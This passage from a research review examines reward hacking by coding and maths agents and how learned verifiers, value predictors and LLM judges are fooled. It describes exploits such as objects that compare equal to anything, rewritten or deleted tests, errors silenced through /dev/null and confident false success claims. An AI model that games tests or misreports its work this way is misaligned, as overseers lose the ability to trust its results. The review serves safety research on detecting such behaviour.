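In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained seven open-weight models on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program. A solution could pass these tests without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, quitting early, or planting a configuration file that the test program loads. They measured the intended outcome with a complete test program that did not affect the reward. In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter coding model, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

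At intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited checker would accept it, and by what mechanism it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers. The model's answers improved first on correctness, at about step 27, then on acceptance, at step 47, and then on mechanisms, at step 103. Exploits did not reach a quarter of the model's own attempts until about step 164. Better answers also predicted more exploitation later. Among saved copies of the model that exploited in under 5% of attempts, those with the best answers exploited in 37% of attempts twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with the worst answers.

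They then copied the model at step 180 and blocked two of the three exploits. Within 60 steps, the remaining exploit made up 85% to 91% of all exploits, and the model's answers about that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began using it more. When they instead switched the reward to the complete tests, the exploit rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03, but the answers hardly changed. After they restored the flawed reward, exploits rose back to a quarter of attempts in 22 steps.

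The two questions about passing mention a limited checker, so good answers show more about what the model can work out when prompted than about what it considers unprompted. The three exploits were also available and earned reward throughout the main run, so the model could learn how the checker behaved by trying to fool it. A predictor trained on exploit-free data cannot do this.

The larger model had the higher exploit rate, as the error split suggests. The 14-billion-parameter model ended with a rate of 0.65, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave poor answers and ended with a rate of 0.08.

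*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit EleutherAI, tests whether such learning extends to new kinds of exploit. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 exploit types, each with its own exploitable verifier, and used one secure verifier as the reference. They fine-tuned language models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS exploited in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at using exploits they could already find when asked.

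With reinforcement learning alone, the Qwen models were very slow to learn exploits, if they learned them at all. Many apparent exploits in those runs were genuine but buggy attempts to solve the task that passed because the verifier's tests were too limited.

Other results on agents also show that exploiting transfers, though unevenly. The models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) also exploited two standard coding benchmarks outside their training tasks, at lower rates on the harder one. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers trained agents so that a removable set of extra weights learned the exploiting behavior. What those weights learned sometimes transferred to other types of exploit in other environments.

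Models can also pick up the idea of exploiting a reward from text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training Anthropic's pretrained models on synthetic documents that discuss exploits without demonstrating any. One set described a Claude that often exploits its reward, and the other a Claude that never does. On tasks that invited exploits, the first set raised the rate in their largest model from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Attempts to overwrite a test function stayed rare, at 0.09% with the first set against 0.02% without it, and realistic further training brought them back to about zero. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and in one of their models the first set did not raise the rate.

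### How far this carries over to predictors

Developers usually build value predictors from language models pretrained on text that includes a great deal about exit codes and test frameworks. Results from EleutherAI and from Hu and colleagues suggest that such models can apply this knowledge to exploits that don't appear in the predictor's training examples. A predictor also has an easier task than an agent, because it only has to recognize that a trick would pass, while the agent has to invent the trick. The predictor's loss directly rewards accurate forecasts of the recorded reward, whereas an agent learns about the checker only as far as this helps it earn reward.

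If the tests instead gave the right verdict on every attempt in the data, $f_I$ and $f_R$ fit equally well, and training does not push the predictor to use what it knows about the checker. The gap between Qwen and GPT-OSS shows that a model can have this knowledge without using it.

The two functions seldom fit real data equally well, though, even when the data contain no exploits. The honest but buggy solutions that EleutherAI found have a recorded reward of 1 and an intended outcome of 0. Any such attempt in a predictor's training set lowers the loss of $f_R$ relative to $f_I$. A developer could therefore remove every exploit and still teach the predictor that incomplete tests let bad code pass. None of these studies trained a value predictor, so it is unknown how strongly a few such labels would affect the score of a new exploit.

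### Changing only the checker

To test whether a predictor has learned how the checker works or relies on correlates of the outcome, one can keep the transcript fixed and change only whether the checker can be fooled. The predictor's input has to include the script that will grade the attempt. One version of the script runs the tests in the agent's own copy of the project, where a rewritten test counts, and the other runs the official tests on a clean copy.

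The table gives the expected scores for the invented exploit from the four-feature example, in which the agent rewrites the failing test, silences the errors and announces success. In a variant, the agent ends with a hesitant note, which changes how the exploit looks, but the checker stays the same.

| Attempt | Checker | $f_I$ | $f_R$ | $f_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, confident note | can be fooled | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
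| Exploit, confident note | cannot be fooled | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Exploit, hesitant note | can be fooled | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Exploit, hesitant note | cannot be fooled | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary good fix, tests untouched | either | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The good fix is there as a control, because a predictor might lower every score when the grading script looks strict. Write $Q(x,c)$ for the score of transcript $x$ under checker $c$, with $x_e$ the exploit, $x_h$ the good fix, $c_1$ the checker that can be fooled and $c_0$ the one that cannot. The quantity to measure is

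$$D = \big[Q(x_e,c_1) - Q(x_e,c_0)\big] - \big[Q(x_h,c_1) - Q(x_h,c_0)\big].$$

$D$ is 1 for $f_R$ and 0 for both $f_C$ and $f_I$. When $D$ is 0, the exploit's score distinguishes $f_C$ from $f_I$, because $f_I$ gives the exploit 0 and $f_C$ does not.

The training data also have to include attempts graded by different scripts, with the scripts visible. Otherwise training won't teach the predictor to use them, and even a predictor that had learned the checker would average over the checkers in its data. If the exploit could fool 30% of them, the most accurate score for it would be 0.3 whichever script the experimenter showed. The underlying language model should also be able to explain the exploit when asked, as in the questions that Beigi and colleagues used. If the model doesn't understand the exploit, $D$ will be 0 whatever the predictor has learned.

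Much of the material already exists. EleutherAI's problems pair exploitable verifiers with a secure one. Beigi and colleagues changed which exploits were rewarded while keeping the tasks the same, though they measured an agent's behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tunes two copies of an agent on matched synthetic documents that imply opposite preferences in the grader, then measures how far their behaviour diverges. Agents trained to exploit were substantially more sensitive to these documents. An experimenter could adapt this method to a predictor that cannot take the script as input. They would fine-tune one copy of the predictor on documents stating that the tests run in the agent's own copy of the project, and another on documents stating that the tests run on a clean copy, then compare the scores the two predictors give the same exploit.

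## Edited tests, hidden errors and confident claims in coding agents

Test edits, clean logs and confident claims all accompany success in honest work, but an agent can produce each of them without fixing anything. The evidence that learned scorers rely on these signals is strongest for confident claims, and there is almost none for edited tests. Nearly all of the evidence comes from models that score finished attempts, not from value predictors that score each step.

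### Edited tests

A programmer who fixes a bug usually adds a test that would have caught it, and many open-source projects ask contributors to do so. An agent that writes such a test has probably understood the bug. But an agent can also exploit the tests by changing a failing one so that the faulty code passes, and both edits look the same in a list of changed files.

The largest source of data on real test edits is pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge or turn down. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examines about 33,600 pull requests that five coding agents made to popular projects in 2025. It cites earlier research on human programmers that suggests maintainers accept pull requests with tests more often. The table gives the share of closed requests that maintainers merged, for all requests and for those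 linked to a reported issue.

| Agent | All, no tests | All, with tests | Issue-linked, no tests | Issue-linked, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70.6% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Codex | 86.2% | 85.2% | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Copilot | 53.8% | 56.8% | 64.4% | 60.5% |
| Cursor | 75.6% | 71.6% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Devin | 60.6% | 44.1% | 61.2% | 26.4% |

For most of these agents, the overall merge rate is about the same with or without tests, but for Devin it is much lower with tests. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found a clearer gap in 4,387 Java and Python requests that changed program code. Maintainers merged 62% of those that also changed tests and 77% of those that didn't. Among the merged requests, 44% changed tests, compared with 62% of the unmerged ones. A predictor using only this feature would therefore multiply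 the odds of a merge by about 0.72 when a request changed tests, whereas the invented example in the earlier section used a factor of 3.

That doesn't settle whether the association is positive or negative, because requests with tests are also much larger. The median Codex request changed 39 lines without tests and 133 with them, and for Claude Code the figures were 183 and 1,736. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes studies in which maintainers merged larger changes less often. A predictor that also reads the size of a change could therefore still learn to rate a request higher when it includes test edits. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares agents' testing with that of human programmers, also shows that pooling projects can hide or even reverse a difference. Most training set-ups record whether the official tests pass rather than whether a request is merged, and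 none of these studies measured how often test edits go with passing those tests.

The same data show that a successful test edit may do little. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the test suites of merged requests with and without the agent's own test changes, and counted how many of the agent's new lines of code the tests executed. The agent's tests raised that number in only 35.9% of the Java requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In some of the other Java requests, the existing tests already covered everything. In the rest, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, and about half of the requests only edited the bodies of existing tests. Most of the Python requests without a gain did add tests, but the new tests never ran the lines the agent had changed. Maintainers merged all of these requests, so training a predictor on merges would treat them all as successes.

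A coding agent can tamper with the tests and still solve the problem correctly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could edit the test files. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script in six attempts, and its solution was correct every time. The researchers think it had learned in training to clean up test files that it wrote itself. In another attempt it modified the test script before its last run, but its solution also passed the original script. EvilGenie trains no predictor, but one fitted to these attempts would be trained on data in which deleting the test script always went with success.

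There is no direct evidence that a learned scorer gives credit for test edits, but there is some evidence on why it might not learn to penalize bad ones. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose model explore each project and write a weighted checklist for the fix, which a second general-purpose model used to score patches. Some items covered integrity, such as not weakening tests. Patches that failed the official tests lost points for unnecessary edits, unmet requirements and likely runtime problems, but most kept their integrity points. Integrity therefore hardly separated good patches from bad ones in ordinary attempts, and a predictor trained on the outcomes of such attempts would gain almost nothing by learning to check for it. The integrity items have weight in the checklist only because the prompt for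 writing it requires them.

### Hidden errors

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes studies in which failing builds and tests are among the main reasons agent pull requests are rejected. An agent can keep errors out of its log by redirecting the error output, by catching an exception and continuing, or by never running the program.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that feedback from human evaluators who see only part of what an agent did can lead to deceptive behaviour. In its example, an assistant tries to install some software and sends the error messages to /dev/null, which discards them. The evaluator sees no error and can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. If the evaluator tends to assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

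An outcome-trained predictor that sees only the log can make the same mistake without any bias towards optimism. As in the four-feature example, it assigns a hidden failure the success rate of recorded attempts whose logs look the same. That rate is close to 1 if the agents in the training data never hid errors. In the 2024 paper's small proof-of-concept experiments, explicitly modelling what the evaluator could not see improved results.

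Most predictors for coding agents also read the agent's commands, so their input includes the redirection to /dev/null. Such a predictor could learn to treat this redirection as a warning sign, but training data without exploits would not teach it to. Programmers also have legitimate reasons to discard output, such as reducing noise.

A log may also be clean because the agent checked nothing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, studied seven coding models and found that only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent may also check the wrong thing. In one of their cases, a model had to write out the edges of a graph. It inspected the files, counted the rows and found nothing wrong, but it failed the task because it had missed the required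 direction of the edges. Neither case involves an exploit, but both leave a clean log like that of a successful attempt.

Recorded outcomes also often fail to reveal errors that an agent hides in the program itself. Dipongkor and colleagues found that error-handling code was the least tested part of agents' changes. Tests never ran 81% of the Python lines and 86% of the Java lines in blocks that catch exceptions, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. If an agent wraps a failing operation in such a block and ignores the exception, the tests will often not reach that code, and the attempt gets the same label as an honest one.

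It is harder to show whether a learned scorer rewards a clean log. The best evidence is a single attempt from experiments mainly about the agent's commentary.

### A verifier trained on outcomes

There is more evidence about confident claims. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that an outcome-trained model uses what agents write about their own work.

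They took Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a language model specialized for code, and fine-tuned it on 5,700 trajectories, half of them correct and half incorrect. Some came from the attempts they had collected to train their coding agent, and others from the trained agent itself. The input was the task description, the full trajectory and the final patch. The model learned to answer YES if the attempt was correct and NO if it wasn't, and its score for an attempt is

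$$s^{EF} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}.$$

This is an execution-free verifier, which reads a finished attempt and runs nothing, but it learns from realized outcomes, as value predictors do.

The agent then made 26 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the verifier chose one attempt per task. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, so no verifier could score higher by choosing among them. A single attempt solved 34.4%. To find out what information the verifier relied on, Jain and colleagues trained further versions on reduced inputs.

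| What the verifier read | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt | Accuracy on single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and trajectory | 42.8% | 71.8% |
| "Traj Thoughts" | 41.4% | 68.8% |
| Patch without trajectory | 37.6% | 68.0% |

Only the patch determines whether the code is correct, yet removing the trajectory lowered the score by 5.2 points (26 tasks), well over half of the verifier's gain over a single attempt.

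Jain and colleagues don't define the label "Traj Thoughts", and the table doesn't make its meaning clear. It most naturally means that this version was given the agent's written thoughts without the patch. If so, a model that wasn't given the code picked almost as well as one given everything, and clearly better than one given only the code. If the label instead means the patch together with the thoughts, the result shows only that the commands and their outputs added little.

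A trajectory also contains legitimate evidence, such as the result of running the program, so the drop from 42.8% to 37.6% doesn't show that the verifier was relying on tone. Jain and colleagues examined the verifier's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to what the model computes at a given point. They used one trajectory, a failed attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, for which the verifier had answered YES. They slid a window along the trajectory and averaged the weights inside it as the verifier produced its answer.

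The two windows with the highest averages were both the agent's own account of its work. In one, a closing list, the agent said it had reproduced the issue, implemented a fix and handled the edge cases. The other began with the agent saying that the fix worked. A fuller version of the analysis shows four windows, one of which contains the output of a script the agent ran to reproduce the bug. The output shows an exit code of 0, which by convention means no error, and two lines that start with "SUCCESS", but the script had tried the fix on only two examples and the fix was still wrong.

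The verifier accepted one wrong attempt that had a confident claim and a clean log, and it gave both a lot of attention. This suggests that they influenced its answer, but it is only one attempt, and attention weights are a weak guide to what a model's answer depends on. A better test would keep the trajectory fixed, rewrite only the closing list in a hesitant tone, and see whether the YES became a NO. The attempt was also an honest failure, so we don't know how the verifier would score an exploit with the same kind of ending.

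### Adding tests that actually run

Jain and colleagues also built an execution-based verifier. A second model, trained on records of an agent writing tests, explores the project and writes about ten new tests for the issue. The verifier first compares the patches on the project's existing tests and gives a score of 0 to any that does worse than the best. Each remaining patch's score $s^{EB}$ is the number of new tests it passes. Used alone, this verifier chose a correct attempt on 43.7% of the tasks, about the same as the learned one.

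On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one, so many patches tied. Some tests didn't reproduce the bug, others failed even on correct solutions, and a few passed wrong patches while failing correct ones.

The hybrid combines the two scores:

$$s^{H} = \mathrm{Top}_n(s^{EF}) + s^{EB},$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_n$ leaves the learned score unchanged for the $n$ attempts that the learned verifier likes best and replaces it with $-\infty$ for all the others. The hybrid reached 51.0%. With the project's existing tests alone in place of the new ones it reached 47.4%, and without the $\mathrm{Top}_n$ filter 49.8%.

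The formula limits the effect of a confident claim. It adds a learned score between 0 and 1 to a whole-number test score, so the learned score only breaks ties among attempts that pass the filter. For example, a wrong patch that passes 6 tests and has a learned score of 0.95 totals 6.95, while a correct patch that passes 7 and has a learned score of 0.05 totals 7.05 and ranks higher. But the filter depends entirely on the learned score, so it can eliminate a correct attempt with a hesitant write-up before its test results count.

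### Judges and the agent's own account

Other studies change only the claims in an attempt about itself, a test that R2E-Gym lacks. Their judges are all general-purpose language models that were prompted to assess attempts, not trained on outcomes for the task. The results therefore show that the weakness exists, but not that outcome training causes it or makes it worse.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine judges on 800 recorded attempts by agents to carry out tasks on websites. Another model rewrote the agents' reasoning but left their actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one attempt, the agent had to book from March 30 but clicked on March 31. The agent originally wrote in its reasoning that it intended to select March 30, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the attempt a failure. After the other model rewrote the reasoning to claim that the site had confirmed the correct date,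 the judge rated the same clicks a success.

The paper measures the false positive rate, the share of failed attempts that a judge rates as successes. Invented progress of this kind raised the rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Rewriting the reasoning in a more confident style, without adding claims, raised it by 5 to 10 points. A judge's performance on the original attempts was a poor predictor of how much the rewriting affected it.

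In a smaller experiment, the agents did the writing themselves. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 tasks. One was prompted to describe problems faithfully, and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Their true success rates were nearly identical. GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how claims inside code affect judges. They took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and removed all comments. The judges assessed the solutions in this form and again with the comment "correct code" at the top. The table gives the Python results, with the rates recalculated as shares of solutions accepted. Overall accuracy is the average over correct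 and incorrect solutions.

| Judge | Wrong code accepted | Correct code accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% → 49.0% | 84.7% → 92.2% | 73.9% → 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% → 48.2% | 79.7% → 88.1% | 71.6% → 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% → 34.7% | 64.2% → 82.8% | 72.5% → 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% → 41.9% | 49.0% → 83.3% | 66.3% → 70.7% |

With the comment added, every judge accepted more wrong code, but two became more accurate overall. The comment is the same on every solution, so it carries no information about which ones are correct. Those two had been rejecting too much correct code, and the comment made them more lenient. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement in the two judges whose acceptance of wrong code had risen most.

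Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. This reduced the effect of the comment on wrong code from 11.7 to 6.7 points, but the judge's accuracy on code without the comment fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The test cases were only text in the judge's answer and were never run.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses a similar manipulation on judges that compare two solutions, attaching a confident justification with a subtle logical flaw to one of them while leaving the code unchanged. An outcome-trained verifier such as the one in R2E-Gym could easily be tested the same way, by replacing the agent's closing summary, leaving the patch alone, and recording the change in the score. R2E-Gym's experiments with reduced inputs can't replace this test, because Jain and colleagues trained a new verifier for each input. Those experiments measure how useful the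 trajectory is for predicting success, but the full verifier might give a confident summary more or less weight than its usefulness suggests.

### When the commentary is good evidence

There is evidence that the agent's commentary contains real information. The share of tasks solved with R2E-Gym's verifier fell by 5.2 points when the verifier couldn't see the trajectory. In *Gaming the Judge*, withholding the original, honest reasoning lowered the share of true successes that a judge recognized, by up to 13 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. Warning judges against the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress, from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, but stronger protection of this kind also made judges miss more real successes. *Gaming the Judge* explains this by saying that such remedies make a judge stricter without making it better at telling real progress from invented progress.

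Using the commentary is therefore sensible when choosing among attempts by an agent that was never optimized against the verifier. The commentary is useful because the agent writes less confidently when things have gone badly. Once failed attempts sound as confident as successful ones, the tone carries no information, but a verifier that has already been trained will still give higher scores to confident attempts. In the experiment with two web agents, changing the prompt was enough to cause this, without any training against the judge.

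An agent's commentary may be safer as a guide to what needs checking. Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models as critics, which could run their own checks in the agent's environment and then sent their findings back for the agent to act on. Some critics saw only the agent's changes, and others also saw its trajectory. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, critics that saw only the changes raised the average success rate by 5.9 or 6.9 points, depending on their instructions, and critics that also saw the trajectory raised it by 8.4 or 9.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the trajectory made no consistent difference (5.1 and 6.6 points without it, 6.1 and 3.9 with it). These critics could run checks to find out whether a claim was false, which R2E-Gym's learned verifier can't do.

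Raghavendra and colleagues instead withheld the trajectory from all their verifiers, citing R2E-Gym's finding. Their judge was given only the problem, the checklist and the final patch. When it chose among 16 attempts by one of their two coding models, 54.2% of its choices were correct, against 39.6% for a random choice and 50.2% for a judge without the checklist. Information about the project seems to make up for at least some of what a judge loses when it isn't shown the agent's commentary. But the agent can still write "correct code" in a comment at the top of the file, which the judge will see in the patch.

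## What happens when an agent is trained against a learned predictor

Training an agent against a predictor is a search for actions that the predictor scores highly. The agent produces many actions, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common. If the predictor overrates an exploit, that exploit can become the agent's usual behaviour, even if it was initially rare and absent from the predictor's data.

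### How selection finds overrated attempts

The simplest form of this search is best-of-N selection, in which the agent makes $N$ attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. An attempt's score is its true quality plus the predictor's error, so an attempt can come first because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. Even if the errors average zero over all attempts, they average more than zero over the chosen attempts. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the chosen attempt's lead over the mean score is error.

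An exploit that the predictor overrates is worse than this, because its error is large and always in the same direction. Here is an invented example. On a certain bug, 1 in 100 of the agent's attempts is an exploit, 5 in 100 are genuine fixes and the rest are honest failures. The predictor scores exploits above fixes, and fixes above failures. The chance that at least one exploit appears among $N$ attempts is

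$$1 - 0.99^N,$$

which is about 0.47 for $N = 64$. The developer keeps an exploit whenever one appears.

| Attempts made | Keeps an exploit | Keeps a genuine fix | Keeps a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 31.3% | 61.0% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 58.7% | 13.8% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 50.7% | 1.9% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

The share of genuine fixes peaks at about 35 attempts and then falls, while the average score of the kept attempt keeps rising. A developer who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop at 35.

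How often the developer keeps an exploit depends on whether the predictor scores it above a good fix. In the earlier example with four features, the predictor gave the exploit 0.80 and an ordinary good fix 0.92. With those scores, the developer keeps an exploit only if the 64 attempts include an exploit and no fix, which happens less than 2% of the time. But on a bug that the agent never fixes, the chance is 47% again. So exploits that score below good work take over first on tasks that are too hard for the agent.

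Training repeats this selection and changes the agent each time. In Choudhury's method, let $\beta$ be the weight on the penalty for drifting from the previous agent. If training reached the optimum of this objective exactly, the new probability of each action would be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose again that the agent can't fix the bug, so it chooses between an exploit scored at 0.80, which it initially picks 1% of the time, and an honest failure scored at 0.03. One round of training multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{0.77/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit rises from 1% to 4.5% in the first round. Each round starts from the agent the last one produced, so if the scores stay the same, the exploit reaches about 51% after three rounds. With $\beta = 0.1$, which means much stronger optimization pressure, a single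 round takes it to 96%.

A rare action has to occur before training can reinforce it, but training runs draw far more than 64 samples. A run that samples 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of including an exploit whose probability is 1 in 10,000.

### Why one-step optimization does not prevent this

MONA removes the agent's incentive to set up later rewards, but the agent can exploit an overrated action without any set-up. If the approval is $Q_\phi(s,a)$, the agent is rewarded for any overestimate in the same step that it takes the action.

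One-step training also selects more often. If a developer samples 16 candidate actions at each turn of a 30-turn attempt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the predictor scores 480 candidates. An overrated action that makes up 1 in 1,000 candidates then has a 38% chance of appearing at least once.

The one-step objective limits the damage in one respect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overrated action at turn 20 makes the earlier turns that led to it look valuable, so the agent learns to steer towards it. A one-step agent gets no credit at turn 19 for what the predictor will overrate at turn 20, at least while the predictor stays fixed. Temporal-difference labels could undo this protection, because they depend partly on the predictor's own scores for neighbouring steps.

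### Rising scores and falling success in a text game

The agent in Choudhury's experiments has this one-step form, because training adds no later rewards to the predictor's score. The score also comes from a true value predictor, so the experiments are the most direct evidence available on what happens when an agent optimizes against one.

Choudhury trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent has 30 turns of typed commands to reach a goal such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent and the predictor both used a language model with 3 billion parameters. The agent wrote pairs of candidate responses, the predictor ranked each pair, and training shifted the agent towards the higher-ranked response.

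An agent trained against a predictor fitted to 10,000 recorded runs improved at first. After 400 training steps, its success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the predicted reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury calls this a clear sign of reward hacking and suggests that either the agent drifted away from the behaviour the predictor learned from or the predictor had too few runs to learn from.

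The gap between predicted reward and success is unusually easy to explain here because the game itself determines whether the agent succeeded. The simulator tracks where the mug is, and the wording of the agent's response can't change that. The recorded reward therefore matches the intended outcome, so the checker's error from the earlier decomposition is zero and the whole gap is forecasting error. In a coding task, the same two curves could also mean that the agent had found a way to fool the tests.

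But the curves don't show which actions the predictor overrated. The agent may have picked up habits that went with success in the recorded runs, which would fit the outcome-correlate account, or it may have reached situations where the predictor's scores were close to random. Another experiment with 10,000 runs gives some evidence of randomness. Success started at 64%, dropped to 32% and then climbed back, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the predictor. Mixing in a second value estimate, fitted to 70,000 runs of a moderately good reference agent, removed most of the instability, and success rose steadily to 82%.

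Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, by training several predictors on different parts of the data. If their errors were unrelated, an action that one predictor overrated by chance would usually get lower scores from the others. But all their scores rose during training. To see why this can happen, suppose that each predictor's error is a shared part plus a part of its own, and that these vary with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_i^2$. The average of $M$ predictors has an error variance of

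$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{M}.$$

Adding more predictors shrinks only the second term. Predictors fitted to runs of the same agent on the same games are trained on data with the same correlates, so they probably share much of their error.

The developer succeeded by letting the agent play again, refitting the predictor to the new runs and training for another round. The table gives success rates on 134 games of a kind the agent had not trained on. The last column gives the rates when the developer also sampled 16 responses at every turn and kept the one the predictor scored highest.

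| Agent | Success alone | Success with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Choudhury's descriptions of these runs give two different figures for the data used in each round, 10,000 and 70,000 attempts, so we can't use them to determine how much data prevents the decline.

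Best-of-16 selection helped every time, even though the trained agents had just optimized the same predictor used for selection. Optimizing a value predictor helps up to a point, and in this game the developer could find that point because each attempt had a reliable success signal. Choudhury leaves open how to find it when measuring success is expensive.

### Scorers that judge a step and scorers that forecast the result

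Most other experiments of this kind use mathematics problems. Some of their scorers learned from labels that mark each step as correct or not, so they are process reward models in the strict sense that Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, insist on. Others learned from outcomes, so they are value predictors.

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on labels from sampled completions, a general-purpose judge or human annotators. Scorers trained on human labels were best at finding the first wrong step in a solution, with an average score of 56.5 out of 100 from about 264,000 samples. Those trained on the judge's labels averaged 46.5 and those trained on completion labels 40.1, both from 860,000 samples. The order reversed when the scorers had to pick the best of eight solutions, with credit only for the final answer, but the differences were small: 65.9% for completion labels,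 65.3% for the judge's and 64.9% for the human ones.

In a collection of solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, a scorer trained on a public set of completion labels located the error in 3.8% of cases, and one trained on human labels located it in 38.2%. A value predictor that gives such a solution a high score is correct, because the answer was right. An agent trained against it is rewarded for steps that tend to come before right answers, whether or not those steps are valid.

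### Training against scorers of mathematical reasoning

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained an agent against one scorer of each kind. Skywork's scorer estimates the probability of success at each step, so it works as a value predictor. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen scorer locates the first error. Its training data include completion labels, but only for solutions where a general-purpose judge located the error in the same place as the labels.

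Before any training, rewording a solution changed the scores from the 7-billion-parameter versions of both scorers by an average of 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the Qwen score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork score by only 0.15. A developer who ran only the rewording test would conclude that both scorers ignore style and would miss this difference.

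Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, with a scorer's output as the only reward. They sum up the result as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, about one problem in 30. Against the Qwen scorer, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

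The agents raised their scores in different ways. The one trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, keeping the mathematics the same. Its average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain.

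This result seems to conflict with the rewording test because the two measure different things. The test reworded ordinary solutions that nobody had optimized for the scorer, while training selects for the particular phrasing that the scorer rates highly. Such phrasing can exist even if rewording changes scores little on average. The test also used the larger Skywork scorer and the training run the smaller one, so some of the difference may come from size. When Tiwari and colleagues optimized inputs directly to raise the scores of flawed solutions, the smallest scorer was far more vulnerable than the two larger ones.

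The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it can't be a reward for right answers either, because the agent's accuracy had barely changed. The model was so small that it could hardly solve any of these problems to begin with. Like the agent that can't find the bug, it had no good way to get a high score, so we can learn little from the experiment about agents that often succeed honestly.

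The agent trained against the Qwen scorer ended up replying to every problem with the same sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step. The scorer had learned to detect mathematical errors rather than whether the problem was solved, and it correctly detected none in this sentence. Features that correlate with the outcome played no part in this failure.

### Empty and irrelevant answers

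Scorers trained only on human step labels fail in a similar way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on PRM800K, a public set of solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong, and used it to train three Qwen models on mathematics problems.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the scores that follow. The opening steps of a solution, which only plan the work, contain few errors and score well, while the later steps that do the calculation often score badly. Training made planning more likely and calculation less likely, until the agent planned without solving anything. This collapse came at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

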